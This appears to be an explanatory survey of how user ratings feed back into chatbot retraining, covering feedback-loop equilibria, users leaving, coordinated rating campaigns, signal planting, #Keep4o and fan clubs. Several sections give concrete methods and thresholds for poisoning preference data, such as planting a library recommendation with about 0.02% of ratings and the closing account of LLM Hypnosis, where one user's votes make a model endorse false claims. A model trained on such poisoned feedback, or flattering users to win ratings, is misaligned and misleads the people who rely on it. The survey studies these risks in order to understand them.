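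Wei and colleagues prove that when users' picks are the only training data (η = 1), every output has an equilibrium in which the model produces only that output and users' taste matches it exactly. The loop converges to one of these equilibria if the model and users' taste both start close enough to it and no other output has the same features. The team also ran experiments from more distant starting points, which the theorem doesn't cover. When the model started with a roughly even mix of CIFAR-10 classes, an initial taste for airplanes led it to produce more than 95% airplanes within 20 rounds, and an initial taste for cats led it to produce mostly cats. When users started with a taste for sport, GPT-2, a small language model they trained on news text, wrote more than 90% sports stories after ten rounds.

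With enough reference data, the loop has only one equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point. In the warmth example, if half of the training data is reference answers, evenly split between warm and plain, the model settles at 50% warm answers whichever kind users preferred at first. If only a fifth is reference data, the model settles at 83% warm or 83% plain, depending on which kind users preferred at first.

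Wei and colleagues' proof covers much less than this. It requires

η(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, with L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ),

where τ measures how consistently users pick the output with the higher reward. Even when they pick almost at random, L_p is about 6, so the proof never applies if picks make up more than a sixth of the data. The experiments used τ = 5, and for that value the limit on η is about one ten-billionth. However, when picks made up 10% of the data, the ten classes stayed close to even for 20 rounds under both initial tastes. The condition is therefore much stricter than it needs to be. But β was only 0.01 in these runs, so users' taste still kept 82% of its initial value at the end. The experiment shows that the models became similar, not that the tastes did.

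Reference data also shifts influence from users to the company, because the equilibrium depends on which reference data the company chooses. Wei and colleagues use this to protect rare kinds of output. Suppose a company wants at least 8% of pictures to be frogs, and reference data makes up 33% of each training set. If 24% of the reference pictures are frogs, those pictures supply 8% of the training set even if users never pick a frog. The team protected four classes this way, and all four stayed above 8%. At the prices the team assigned to each class, this cost a third less than the evenly mixed reference data that also met the target.

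All of this assumes that people come to like what they see often. Wei and colleagues cite some support, experiments in which writing assistants with built-in opinions shifted users' views, but coming to like a chatbot's tone is different from adopting its opinions. People can also tire of what they see often, and after months of warm answers a user may sincerely find the next one cloying and press thumbs-down. Her ratings would then resemble those of users who exaggerate in proportion to their dissatisfaction, and could produce the same swings from one model to the next.

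### Users who leave

Sincere users can also change the loop by leaving it. If a chatbot serves one group badly, its members use it less and supply fewer prompts and ratings, so the next model learns even less about them. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, simulated this with language models that continued news articles from left- and right-leaning American outlets. In each of three rounds, they trained the next model on 5,000 continuations from the current one. They reduced the share of left-leaning articles from 40% to 22% to represent a group leaving. (The paper gives conflicting accounts of which side started with more articles, but these percentages imply it was the right.) A classifier then judged the leaning of each model's continuations of 1,000 test articles, half from each side.

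With Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the share of right-leaning continuations rose from 56% to 71% when each new model started from the previous one's weights. Training on text written by people, with the left-leaning share reduced in the same way, raised the right-leaning share only to 60%. Most of the drift therefore came from training the model on its own text.

Results for the older Llama 2 7B cast more doubt on the effect of departures. The right-leaning share rose from 58% to 74% when the left-leaning group shrank, and to 75% when that group stayed at 40%. Both runs used new prompts in every round. A third run, which kept the group at 40% but reused the same prompts, reached 71%. Wang and colleagues conclude that departures can speed up the drift, mainly by comparing the first run with the third, but those runs also differ in their prompts. In another set of runs, which started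 with 20% left-leaning articles, the model ended with 1.5 points more bias when the group shrank than when it stayed fixed, a difference that could easily be chance with 1,000 test articles.

In a preliminary test closer to a rating loop, the team trained the model on pairs of better and worse continuations, which they ranked only by writing quality. The right-leaning share then fell from 63% to 61%. In a different task, the group that shrank was a set of hard maths problems. The accuracy gap between easy and hard problems narrowed, but the model became worse at maths overall, so the smaller gap was not a sign of improvement for either group.

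Wang and colleagues set the shrinking shares in advance rather than observing real users quit, so their experiments don't show how bad a model has to be before people leave. But departures can mislead a company even before it retrains the model, because the people who stay are the ones who like it.

### Telling the causes apart

Suppose a chatbot has 100 raters who each rate the same number of warm answers. Sixty of them like warmth and approve of 80% of these answers, while the other forty like plainness and approve of 20%. Overall approval is 56%. A month later it is 65%, and at least four different changes could explain the rise:

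| What changed | Approval among the warm group | Approval among the plain group | Raters in each group | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 20% | 60 and 40 | 56% |
| The warm answers got better | 89% | 29% | 60 and 40 | 65% |
| The plain group got used to warmth | 80% | 42.5% | 60 and 40 | 65% |
| Half of the plain group left | 80% | 20% | 60 and 20 | 65% |
| The warm group rated strategically | 95% | 20% | 60 and 40 | 65% |

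A company that sees only the overall approval rate can't tell these apart. It may not know which group a rater belongs to. The total number of ratings would fall if people left, but it also changes with holidays, new features and button design.

Departures are easiest to detect if the company can recognise the same user from month to month. It can then compare the ratings of only those users who rated in both months. If their approval hasn't changed, the rise in overall approval came from a change in who was rating. A company that removes user IDs before it analyses ratings can't make this comparison.

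To tell whether the answers have improved or users' tastes have changed, the company could show users some of last month's answers again, mixed in with new ones. If approval of the old answers is still 56%, the new answers are probably better. If it has risen to 65%, the users have changed, either in what they like or in how they rate. The company could then check whether exposure to the model changed their taste by keeping a random group on the old version for several months. Both groups would rate the same set of answers at the end, and a difference in their ratings would show the effect of using the new version, as long as equal shares of each group had stayed.

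To detect strategy, the company could compare ratings that users know will train a model with ratings they know will not, in an experiment like the one with different messages beside the thumbs buttons. If everyone sees answers from the same model, answer quality, users' tastes and departures should be the same on average in both groups. If approval rises from 56% to 65% in both, strategy explains none of the rise. If it rises only among users whose ratings count, knowledge of the training explains all of it. The company would have to ask everyone in both groups to rate, because the message could otherwise change who does.

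A difference between the two groups could still come from a norm, as it may have in the ultimatum games. To test for this, the company could make the chatbot warmer for a random part of each group and then ask for ratings of the same fixed set of answers. Strategic users who find the new version too warm would approve of fewer warm answers, but only in the group whose ratings count. People who are tired of warmth would approve of fewer in both groups. People who rate by a fixed idea of what a good assistant should do would not change their ratings.

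If OpenAI had run such a comparison before the April update, it might well have found no difference. People who sincerely enjoy an agreeable answer will press thumbs-up whether or not the rating trains anything, and a rule that removed every reason to misreport would not change those ratings. OpenAI would have had to ask users again later whether they still valued the answers.

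## How a coordinated minority can steer retraining

A group of users can pull the model toward a shared goal by agreeing on how they will rate, whereas the loops described so far had no organiser. Researchers call such a group a collective and what it does algorithmic collective action.

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, began the formal study of such groups. They write the company's training data as a mixture,

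D = αD_h + (1 − α)D₀,

where D₀ is the data that users produce without a plan, D_h is the data that members produce by following an agreed rule h, and α is the collective's share. The collective's success, S(α), measures how well the trained model meets its goal. The critical mass for a given level of success is the smallest α at which some rule achieves it.

### Ten percent of the ratings

In the warmth example, the company sets each new model's warmth to the mean report. Suppose ordinary users want 5 and report 5, while a collective that supplies 10% of the reports always reports 10. The next model's warmth is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5, and later models stay at 5.5 because nobody's report depends on the current warmth.

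To reach a target warmth T greater than 5, the collective needs to supply a share (T − 5)/5 of the reports. When the warmth is T, each ordinary report pulls it down by T − 5 and each member's report pulls it up by 10 − T. The two pulls balance at that share. Hardt and colleagues derive a formula of this kind for any convex loss. The top of the scale limits how far each member can pull the warmth up. If reports could go up to 100, the collective could raise the warmth to 5.5 with about half a percent of the reports.

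Ordinary users may push back. If they exaggerate in proportion to their dissatisfaction, with k = 0.5, they report 7.5 − 0.5θ when the warmth is θ. The warmth then settles where

θ = 0.9(7.5 − 0.5θ) + 0.1 × 10,

which gives about 5.34. If they worked out their best reports, as in the earlier voting game, they would cancel the collective's influence completely. With nine ordinary users to each member, they would each report 4.44, and the mean would return to 5. The collective does best when everyone else is sincere.

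A collective also makes the loop settle faster, so a company can't conclude from a stable loop that nobody is steering it. Only 90% of the reports react to the current model, so each round multiplies the error by 0.45 instead of 0.5. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in general, a collective with a fixed plan multiplies the convergence factor εβ/γ by 1 − α. In the warmth example, a collective can even stabilize a loop that would otherwise swing from one end of the scale to the other. With k = 1.2 and a collective supplying 30% of the reports, the factor is 0.84 and the warmth settles at about 5.8.

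### Two percent of users, half of the ratings

Hardt and colleagues assume that each person contributes one data point, so a collective's share of users is also its share of the data. With ratings, its share of the data can be larger, because a committed member can submit many ratings.

Suppose 2% of users belong to the collective and rate half of the answers they receive, while everyone else rates one answer in a hundred. If all users receive equally many answers, the collective's share of the ratings is

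(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 50.5%.

If the other users rate sincerely, warmth settles at about 7.5, although 98% of users want 5. If they exaggerate with k = 0.5, it still settles at about 7.0.

A collective can be smaller when other users rate less often. If everyone else gave hearts at the rate Meta's users did, about one per thousand messages, a collective of 0.1% of users could supply a third of all hearts by giving one to every second message.

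### Planting a rare signal

A collective can achieve much more with a small share if its goal concerns something that ordinary data seldom contains. Hardt and colleagues call this planting a signal. The signal is a change g that members make to an input x, and the collective wants the model to give every changed input the label y*. Its success is

S(α) = the probability that f(g(x)) = y*,

where f is the trained classifier (a model that assigns labels to inputs) and x is an ordinary input chosen at random.

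Suppose some programmers want a coding chatbot to recommend a little-known software library. They ask it for answers that recommend the library and give each one a thumbs-up. The input is a conversation with an answer, the signal is the recommendation, and the label is the thumbs-up. The programmers succeed to the extent that the reward model predicts a thumbs-up for ordinary answers with the recommendation added.

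For a classifier that always picks the more likely label in its training data, Hardt and colleagues prove that

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ.

Here ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal, and Δ measures how strongly those data favour another label. If ordinary users rate answers that recommend the library thumbs-down 60% of the time and thumbs-up 40%, Δ is 0.2.

For each possible answer containing the signal, the proof compares the thumbs-ups that members add with ordinary users' surplus of thumbs-downs over thumbs-ups. The classifier predicts a thumbs-up wherever the members' contribution is larger. If the signal is rare, ordinary users rate few such answers, so they can outweigh the members on only a few of them.

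Suppose there are a million ratings and ξ is one in ten thousand. Ordinary users then rate about 100 answers that recommend the library, with 20 more thumbs-downs than thumbs-ups. If those answers were all alike, 21 thumbs-ups from the collective would create a thumbs-up majority. Because the bound also has to cover answers that differ, it takes about 200 ratings, or 0.02% of the total, to guarantee 90% success. If 1% of ordinary answers already recommended the library, the same guarantee would take about 2% of the ratings, and if half of them did, it would take 50%. A collective that wants more warmth is closer to the last case, since every answer has some degree of warmth and every ordinary rating may reflect it.

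The bound weakens when the classifier fits its data poorly. If its estimate of the label probabilities can be off by up to τ, Δ in the formula becomes ((1 − τ)Δ + τ)/(1 − 2τ). An error of 0.1 raises Δ from 0.2 to 0.35, so the collective needs more ratings. A company that trains its reward model better therefore also makes the model easier to steer in this way.

A collective can plant a signal without giving any false labels, so a rule that detected every false rating would miss it. Members add the signal only to examples that already have the label they want and leave their other data unchanged. In the library example, they would ask for the recommendation only in answers they sincerely like. If every kind of ordinary answer has at least a 40% chance of a thumbs-up, the bound for this strategy guarantees 90% success with about 1,500 ratings in a million instead of 200.

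### Fewer than 125 résumés

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict each person's skills, such as web development. The simulated collective inserted an unusual dash after every 20 words of its members' résumés and changed their labels to a skill of its choice. The researchers then put the dash into résumés the model had never seen and counted how often it predicted that skill. The collective succeeded consistently with well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés.

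When members could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill, or between 1% and 5% of the whole dataset. The model then reliably included the skill among its predictions, but did not reliably rank it first. The strategy worked much better when part of the other data had random labels, because the collective was competing with weaker patterns. Thumbs ratings are also noisy, which probably helps a collective in the same way.

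More rounds of training also raised the success rate, as the theory predicts. The spacing of the dashes hardly mattered, because one dash was enough to make a résumé unlike the rest.

These experiments cover only the classifier. In the usual procedure for chatbots, a reward model only scores answers, so a planted signal has no effect unless the chatbot sometimes writes it. With a KL penalty of weight β, a reward of r multiplies an answer's original probability by e^(r/β) before rescaling, as in the earlier analysis of users' picks. If β is 0.5 and the collective has raised the reward for recommending the library by 2 points, the factor is about 55. This changes almost nothing on most questions, where a recommendation that appeared once in a million answers now appears 55 times. But when a programmer asks which library to use for exactly this task, a chatbot that used to name this one in 2%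 of its answers now names it in about 53%.

### Why ratings are a strong lever

Zhu and colleagues ask how much users gain by coordinating instead of each acting in her own interest. A user acting alone treats the model as fixed because her data barely changes it, while a collective chooses its data knowing which model the company will train as a result. The benefit of coordination, B, is the difference between users' average payoffs in the two cases once the model has settled.

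In their example that fits ratings best, users can freely change their labels but not the inputs. The company wants to predict the labels accurately, so its loss is (f(x) − y)². Users want the predictions to follow some target g(x), so their payoff is −(f(x) − g(x))². A user acting alone has no influence on the predictions and reports her true label. If everyone reports g(x) instead, the company learns the target exactly, and users gain the average squared distance between the target and what the model would have learned from true labels.

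Raters can't rewrite an answer, but they can choose which rating to give it. Suppose users enjoy flattering answers and would sincerely approve of 60% of them, but they think flattery is bad for them and want the reward model to predict only 20% approval. If they all rate sincerely, the model predicts 60%. If they all agree to approve of one flattering answer in five, it predicts 20%, and the benefit is (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16. If only half of them join in while the rest rate sincerely, they can lower the prediction only to 30%, by giving every flattering answer a thumbs-down.

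Labels give the collective so much influence because the company trains the model to match users' ratings. Any consistent change in the ratings therefore moves the model, and the collective chooses the direction. In principle the benefit has no upper limit, since the target can be as far from users' true labels as the scale allows.

For other cases, Zhu and colleagues prove a bound. When the model has a single adjustable number, it is

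B ≤ Φ²/(2μ), with Φ = (a × b)/H.

All three parts of Φ are measured at the model that results when users don't coordinate. The slope a is how quickly users' average payoff would change if the model moved. The slope b is how quickly the company's loss on the collective's data would change, which determines how hard that data pushes the model. H is the curvature of the loss, and the same push can move the model further when the loss is flatter. The constant μ measures how sharply users' payoff falls as they depart from their best plan. The benefit can be large only if users would gain from moving the model and their data can move it.

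Zhu and colleagues illustrate the bound with users who can place their data at any corner of a triangle. The company puts its model at the average position. Users want the model to lie between two particular corners and to be close to their own data. When equal numbers choose each corner, the model is at the centre, and no user gains by moving alone. If they agree to use only those two corners, the model moves to the midpoint between them. If each corner is a distance of 1 from the centre, this raises the average payoff by 0.75, below the bound of 1.

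### When coordination gains nothing

The benefit is zero if users' payoff is a fixed positive or negative multiple of the company's loss. Once retraining has settled, the company has minimised its loss on the current data, so the slope of the loss is zero. The slope of the users' payoff is then zero too, which makes Φ zero.

When users' utility is a negative multiple of the company's prediction loss, users and the company want the same thing. If users only want the company to predict their reports accurately, each user already does what a collective would ask of her.

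When the raters' payoff is a positive multiple of the company's error, the raters and the company want opposite things. Suppose raters want only to make the company's predictions wrong, and their payoff is its squared error on the warmth scale. When the warmth is 5, each rater does best by reporting 0 or 10, even without coordinating. If half report 0 and half report 10, the mean stays at 5 and the average squared error is 25, the most that reports between 0 and 10 can produce. A collective couldn't do better, because the company would fit its model to whatever pattern the collective chose.

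Most organised raters probably fall between these extremes. The programmers with a favourite library need the reward model to be accurate about the ratings they supply, but don't care whether it is accurate about anything else. Zhu and colleagues used credit-scoring data to simulate a range of such cases, with users misreporting either their age or their number of dependents. The assumptions behind the bound didn't hold in these simulations, but the benefit still rose and fell with Φ, and Φ correctly indicated that misreporting age was more effective.

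### Why a larger collective can do worse

A collective can overshoot its goal. Suppose its members want a warmth of 6 and always report 10. If they submit 20% of the reports, they get 6. If they submit 40%, they get 7, which is as far from their goal as the 5 they would have had without a collective. To get 6 at that size, they should have lowered their reports to 7.5.

Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated three plans, each tuned for a collective of a different size (30%, 50% or 80% of the population). Members' payoff rose until the collective reached the size its plan was tuned for, then fell. The researchers also derived a test for whether a plan is worth extending to more people, based on whether the change that helps members also lowers the company's loss on their data.

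Members of a collective can do worse as it grows, even if it always adjusts to the best plan for its size. This happened in a simulation where users gained exactly what the lender lost. When only a few borrowers misreport their age, their data barely affects the model. When many do, the lender's next model adapts to the false data, and each borrower gains less by lying. This effect matters less to people who rate a shared chatbot, because they care about how the next model behaves and the company does not judge them by their ratings.

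Organisers may not know enough to avoid pushing too far. To choose the right report in the warmth example, they must know their share of the ratings and what everyone else reports, and companies seldom publish either. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, stress that a collective must estimate its effect before it acts, because its members may take risks by changing their data. The paper presents methods for making this estimate from data that members can observe.

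Members can pool their sincere opinions to estimate what the public thinks, but this works only if they resemble the public. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) assume this resemblance in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, then show how their guarantees weaken without it. People who organise for a warmer chatbot presumably like warmth more than most. If they took their own tastes as typical, they would overestimate how much warmth the public wants and push less than they needed to.

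### Free-riding

Like the 10,000 exaggerating raters described earlier, members of any collective have a reason to leave the effort to the others. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), on collective action against models trained with privacy protections, traces this problem to the economist Mancur Olson. Hardt and colleagues adapt Olson's argument to training data. Suppose joining costs c, a collective of size α gives each member a benefit S(α), and outsiders receive a share s of that benefit. Joining pays if S(α) − c > s × S(α), or equivalently if

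S(α) > c/(1 − s).

Suppose full success is worth 1, members give up 0.1 by joining, and outsiders get half the benefit. Joining is then worthwhile once the collective's success exceeds 0.2. Above that level the collective sustains itself, because everyone outside has a reason to join. Someone who wanted it to exist could pay the first members until it was large enough to reach that level. If outsiders get 95% of the benefit, success would have to exceed 2, but its maximum is 1.

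The warmth of a shared chatbot is an extreme case, since outsiders get the same model as members and s is 1. A selfish person then has no reason to join, however successful the group is. A secret signal benefits only members, because a freelancer who doesn't know about the dash can't put it in her résumé. Purely selfish groups should therefore be more common where the signal is private, while groups that want to change a model for everyone depend on loyalty or conviction. Pressing a button a few times a day takes so little effort that mild enthusiasm may be enough, although the members in the earlier example, who rate half of everything they read, would need more.

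### Members who make mistakes

In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with members who misunderstood their instructions. Members were supposed to insert a particular bracket after every 20 words and change the label to "software developer", but some used the wrong character, put it in the wrong places or gave a random label.

Wrong labels reduced the collective's success the most. When the collective made up 0.5% of the data, success fell from nearly 100% to below 60% as more members got both the character and the label wrong. Success fell much less when they got only the character wrong. Using the wrong character did more harm than putting the right one in the wrong place.

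A collective that made up 0.25% of the data, with 10% of members making mistakes, did better than one that made up 0.5%, with 40% making mistakes. The larger collective had more members who followed the plan correctly (0.30% of the data against 0.225%). The mistaken members therefore weakened the signal, presumably because the model was trained on similar résumés with random labels.

A rating is a label, so a member who presses the wrong button makes the more harmful kind of mistake. If a collective submits 10% of the warmth reports and a fifth of its members misread the scale and report 0, warmth rises from 5 to only 5.3 instead of 5.5. The group loses two-fifths of its effect because each mistaken member also cancels out one who rated correctly. An instruction such as "press thumbs-down on any cold answer" can lead to such mistakes, since members have to judge what counts as cold.

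### Rival collectives

A second collective can do the same damage, on purpose or by accident. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025), two groups planted signals in the same set of résumés. A group's success rate could fall from nearly 100% when it acted alone to about 25% when both acted. The worst conflicts arose when the groups used the same signal for different labels, but groups that used different characters as signals sometimes undermined each other too. The later noise study suggests that the model may treat similar-looking characters as the same signal.

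That study also extends the bound of Hardt and colleagues to two groups. For an optimal classifier, a rival lowers the first group's guaranteed success by

(α₂/α₁) × (overlap) × (conflict),

where α₁ and α₂ are the shares of the first group and its rival. The overlap is the proportion of the rival's data that contains the first group's signal, and the conflict measures how strongly that data favours a different label. If the groups are equally large and 30% of the rival's ratings are thumbs-downs on answers that recommend the first group's library, the guarantee falls by 30 percentage points. A rival three times as large would take away 90 points.

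Battiloro and colleagues extend the analysis to any number of collectives with limited training data. For each signal, they weigh a collective's own contribution against everyone else's, allowing for sampling error and a suboptimal classifier. Another collective's conflict term can be negative, which means its data helps. Collectives with compatible goals can therefore strengthen one another without a common organiser. A collective that knows nothing about the others can still calculate its own guarantee, but it must assume the worst about them, which makes the guarantee weaker.

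Rival groups can hide each other's influence from the company. If one group submits 10% of the reports and always answers 10, while another submits 10% and always answers 0, the mean warmth remains 5, which is what ordinary users want. The company gets the right model even though a fifth of the reports are false. If one group then loses interest, the warmth moves by half a point although no ordinary user has changed her mind.

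Rival groups can also compete by adding members. In tests on film ratings, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues found that a group's size mattered more than how similar its members' tastes were. The groups tried to promote or demote particular films by giving them the highest or lowest possible rating.

### Coordination that helps outsiders

For *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw. Some users do this to promote work they believe the algorithm suppresses. Fedorova and colleagues argue that such campaigns can benefit some people without making anyone worse off, and that the platform can benefit too.

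In this model, the platform holds a table of how much each user likes each item. It can't learn the whole table, so it keeps only the patterns whose strength, called a singular value, meets a cutoff. It then recommends to each user the item with the highest estimated rating and breaks ties in favour of popular items.

Suppose 100 people like a popular film and nine others like a niche film, and each person rates their favourite 1 and the other film 0. Each group's singular value is the square root of its size, so the values are 10 and 3. If the platform discards singular values below 4, it loses the niche group's preference and recommends the popular film to all 109 people.

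Now suppose 25 fans of the popular film also rate the niche film 0.8, although they have no interest in it. The weaker pattern rises to about 4.5, above the cutoff, so the platform learns both patterns and the nine fans of the niche film get it. The 25 members still get the popular film because they rated it 1, which is higher than 0.8. If they had rated the niche film 1.2, the platform would have given them that film instead.

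Fedorova and colleagues prove a general result of this kind under several assumptions:

- There is a majority and a minority with separate tastes. (They also extend the result to groups whose tastes overlap.)
- Every pattern in the majority's tastes is stronger than every pattern in the minority's, and the cutoff lies between them.
- Members raise their ratings of the niche item enough to lift it over the cutoff, but not so much that the platform misjudges their own tastes.

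Members must also care at least a little about the minority, since they gain nothing themselves. The welfare measure counts only how much people like the platform's recommendations, so it leaves out the members' effort.

The platform gains if its goal is to recommend what people like. It also gains if its goal is engagement, measured as the sum of all ratings, which rises from 109 to 129 in the film example. The second gain is less convincing because the extra 20 comes entirely from ratings of a film the raters don't want to see.

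For a more realistic test, Fedorova and colleagues trained a small language model on data from the reading site Goodreads to recommend books for young adults. They simulated a campaign in which 80% of the readers who mostly liked the 30 most popular books added niche books and authors to their reading histories. Recommendations for fans of the niche books improved considerably, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But most organisers could not hope to recruit nearly that many mainstream readers, and the test doesn't show whether a small campaign would work.

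The argument depends on the platform's ability to give different people different things. If a chatbot has a single level of warmth, a collective that moves it from 5 to 5.5 leaves everyone who wanted 5 worse off. The argument fits better where a chatbot can tell from the conversation what a user needs. Speakers of a small language, for example, may supply too few ratings for a reward model to learn what a good answer in their language looks like, and better answers for them needn't make the English ones worse. Anyone can add a niche book to their reading history, but mainstream users would struggle to help here because people who can't read the language can't tell which answers deserve a thumbs-up.

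## Evidence from user campaigns and manipulated feedback

In early August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, thousands of people posted petitions and protests, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back. This is probably the best-documented campaign by chatbot users, but it worked through public pressure, and nobody has shown that ratings contributed. The evidence on manipulated ratings comes from lab experiments in which researchers act as both the users and the company.

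### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts that carried the hashtag between 6 and 14 August. Only 381 accounts wrote them, about four posts each. Around 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described how the writer's work depended on it. A later study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), classified about 57,000 posts. Its collective action category covers petitions, community action and efforts to keep the topic visible.

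Posts that complained about losing the choice of model were almost twice as likely as other posts to mention users' rights (28% against 15%). They were slightly more likely to express grief, but that difference could easily be chance. Lai concludes that the loss of choice helped turn private disappointment into collective protest. These are only correlations, and they are less certain than a sample of 1,482 posts suggests because many accounts posted repeatedly. Lai also warns that people write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or outrage. A company that reads them has to allow for this exaggeration and for the fact that posters are self-selected, just as it does with ratings.

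In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had earlier restored the model after some paying users said they needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. It added that this feedback "directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2", which had improved personalities and more ways to customise answers, including controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These controls come close to the remedy of letting each user set the warmth of her own assistant.

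The announcement doesn't explain how the feedback shaped the new models. OpenAI's staff could have rewritten the system prompt, chosen different training examples or changed the weights of the reward signals just because they had read the complaints. Supporters of GPT-4o may also have pressed thumbs-down on GPT-5's answers, but the announcement doesn't mention thumbs ratings. #Keep4o is therefore good evidence that public pressure can change a company's decisions, but it isn't evidence that coordinated thumbs ratings can change a model.

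The second protest failed. In February 2026, during a live podcast with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the host said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February as planned, though business and education customers could use it inside custom chatbots until 3 April (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

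OpenAI wrote that by the January announcement, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this could be about 100,000 people. The percentage may understate the model's support, because OpenAI offered it only to paying users after August. If the 0.1% is a share of all users and one user in twenty pays, 2% of the users who could choose GPT-4o did so.

The figure may also include some strategic use. Altman had said in August that OpenAI would watch how many people used GPT-4o when it decided how soon to retire the model. Supporters who knew this had a reason to select GPT-4o even for tasks that another model did better. If many of them did so, the figure overstates the model's sincere following.

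In August, few posts discussed moving to another service, which Lai attributes to users' belief that the character they knew could exist only on OpenAI's platform. By February, some users were building their own copies through OpenAI's developer service, which still offered GPT-4o. If users like these stop rating ChatGPT's answers, the company's next batch of ratings will contain fewer from people who want a warmer model.

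### How fan clubs learn what works

Pop fans in China have much more practice at influencing algorithms. In *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) followed 43 organisers from 12 fan clubs between 2021 and 2023. Each club had from 100,000 to more than a million followers, and members liked, shared, commented on and replayed videos to make their favourite singers more visible.

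The organisers estimated that about 10% of a club's followers took part in simple daily tasks, 3% to 5% in complicated ones, and up to 20% at important moments such as an album release. If they are right, a club with 500,000 followers can get 50,000 people to do simple tasks on an ordinary day. Loyalty to the singer brings in enough people even though most followers leave the work to others.

Organisers work out a platform's rules by trial and error, starting from instructions that other clubs have published. An employee of the company behind Weibo, a Chinese social network, told one organiser that a topic was more likely to trend if people interacted with its top post. Her club tried this, the topic trended for about two hours, and she took that as proof. She had no similar topic to compare it with, so she couldn't know whether it would have trended anyway.

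Clubs can also draw opposite conclusions about the same platform. One organiser believed that YouTube counts at most five views of a video per day from a logged-in user. Chinese fans often watch more than that, so they stay logged out, while fan groups abroad tell their members to log in so that every view counts.

Some tactics can backfire. Organisers believe that Weibo treats long chains of replies from low-status accounts as the work of bots and pushes them to the bottom. Clubs for Chinese celebrities are often too large to control, so organisers tell all members to avoid such chains, while the smaller clubs for Korean pop groups allow them only from members whose accounts qualify. In the earlier résumé experiments, too, a smaller group that followed its plan did better than a larger one that made mistakes.

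Xiao and colleagues relied on the organisers' judgment of what worked, and two of the researchers took part in the campaigns. The platforms' reactions are better evidence. In December 2020, Weibo gave entertainment its own trending list after fans had repeatedly pushed their topics up the main one. In 2023, the Korean music service Melon stopped counting muted plays, which fans had used to raise their favourites in the charts. The companies would have had little reason to make these changes if the tactics had had no effect.

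Successful campaigns probably attract more attention than failures, though. Xiao and colleagues cite research that found more than 99% of Change.org petitions for better privacy protection never reached "victory".

Fans can see within hours whether a topic has trended, but a chatbot user who wants to change the next model may wait months for it, and the new model will differ from the old one in many other ways. In *Please don't retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one participant thanked the company for improvements to GPT-5.4 that had appeared within a couple of weeks of their complaint. The complaint might have helped, but the participant had no way to check.

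In the same thread, a user who had been invited to review a conversation after pressing thumbs-down urged others to look for similar invitations "so we can all together make the models better". Others replied that they had received none, and the first user's invitation turned out to refer to the wrong message. These users seem to have been reporting what they thought, and they made no agreement about how to rate. The thread is only an anecdote, but it shows how a group with a shared complaint might begin to coordinate.

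### When a temporary campaign changes a recommender

Fans who raise a song's chart position by driving up its plays do not steer a model through retraining, because the chart only counts plays. Recommendation algorithms, however, learn from what people click, and the clearest field evidence on this comes from a campaign that a platform ran itself.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment with a temporary campaign, part of a content moderation effort meant to do social good. The campaign changed how people used the platform, and the recommendation algorithm learned from the new behaviour. Users remained more engaged after the campaign ended. The mix of categories in their feeds had also shifted, which helps distinguish the algorithm's learning from simpler explanations, such as that the campaign had persuaded people or that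 they enjoyed its novelty.

A short campaign can therefore have a lasting effect through the data it leaves behind. Users may not be able to organise one with the same effect, because they would have to recruit people one by one, while a platform can reach everyone it chooses. The platform in the experiment also didn't intend the result, so the experiment provides little evidence of how precisely anyone could steer an algorithm this way.

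*CoSimRec* (2026) measures the effect of an organised group by running a simulated recommender twice with the same users and items, once with coordinated accounts and once without. The effect is how much more often ordinary users see the promoted content in the first run. This comparison subtracts the exposure the content would have had anyway, which the organiser on Weibo could not subtract. But both the users and the coordinated accounts are simulated, so the results depend on how well the simulation imitates people.

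### One user's votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single user could plant false claims in a language model using only prompts and votes. Earlier studies of poisoned preference data, such as *Best-of-Venom* and *PoisonBench* (both 2024), typically assumed an attacker who controlled both the prompts and the model's answers. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* could not write the answers, and had to get the model to produce a false one before voting for it.

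The team mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with about 7 billion weights. In the main tests, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples. The rest came from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users' feedback. The team trained the model with KTO, a method that makes liked answers more probable and disliked ones less probable without a separate reward model.

In one test, the attacker voted for false statements about an invented animal. Before training, the model chose the false statement over the correct one in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the kind of prompt the attacker used. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%.

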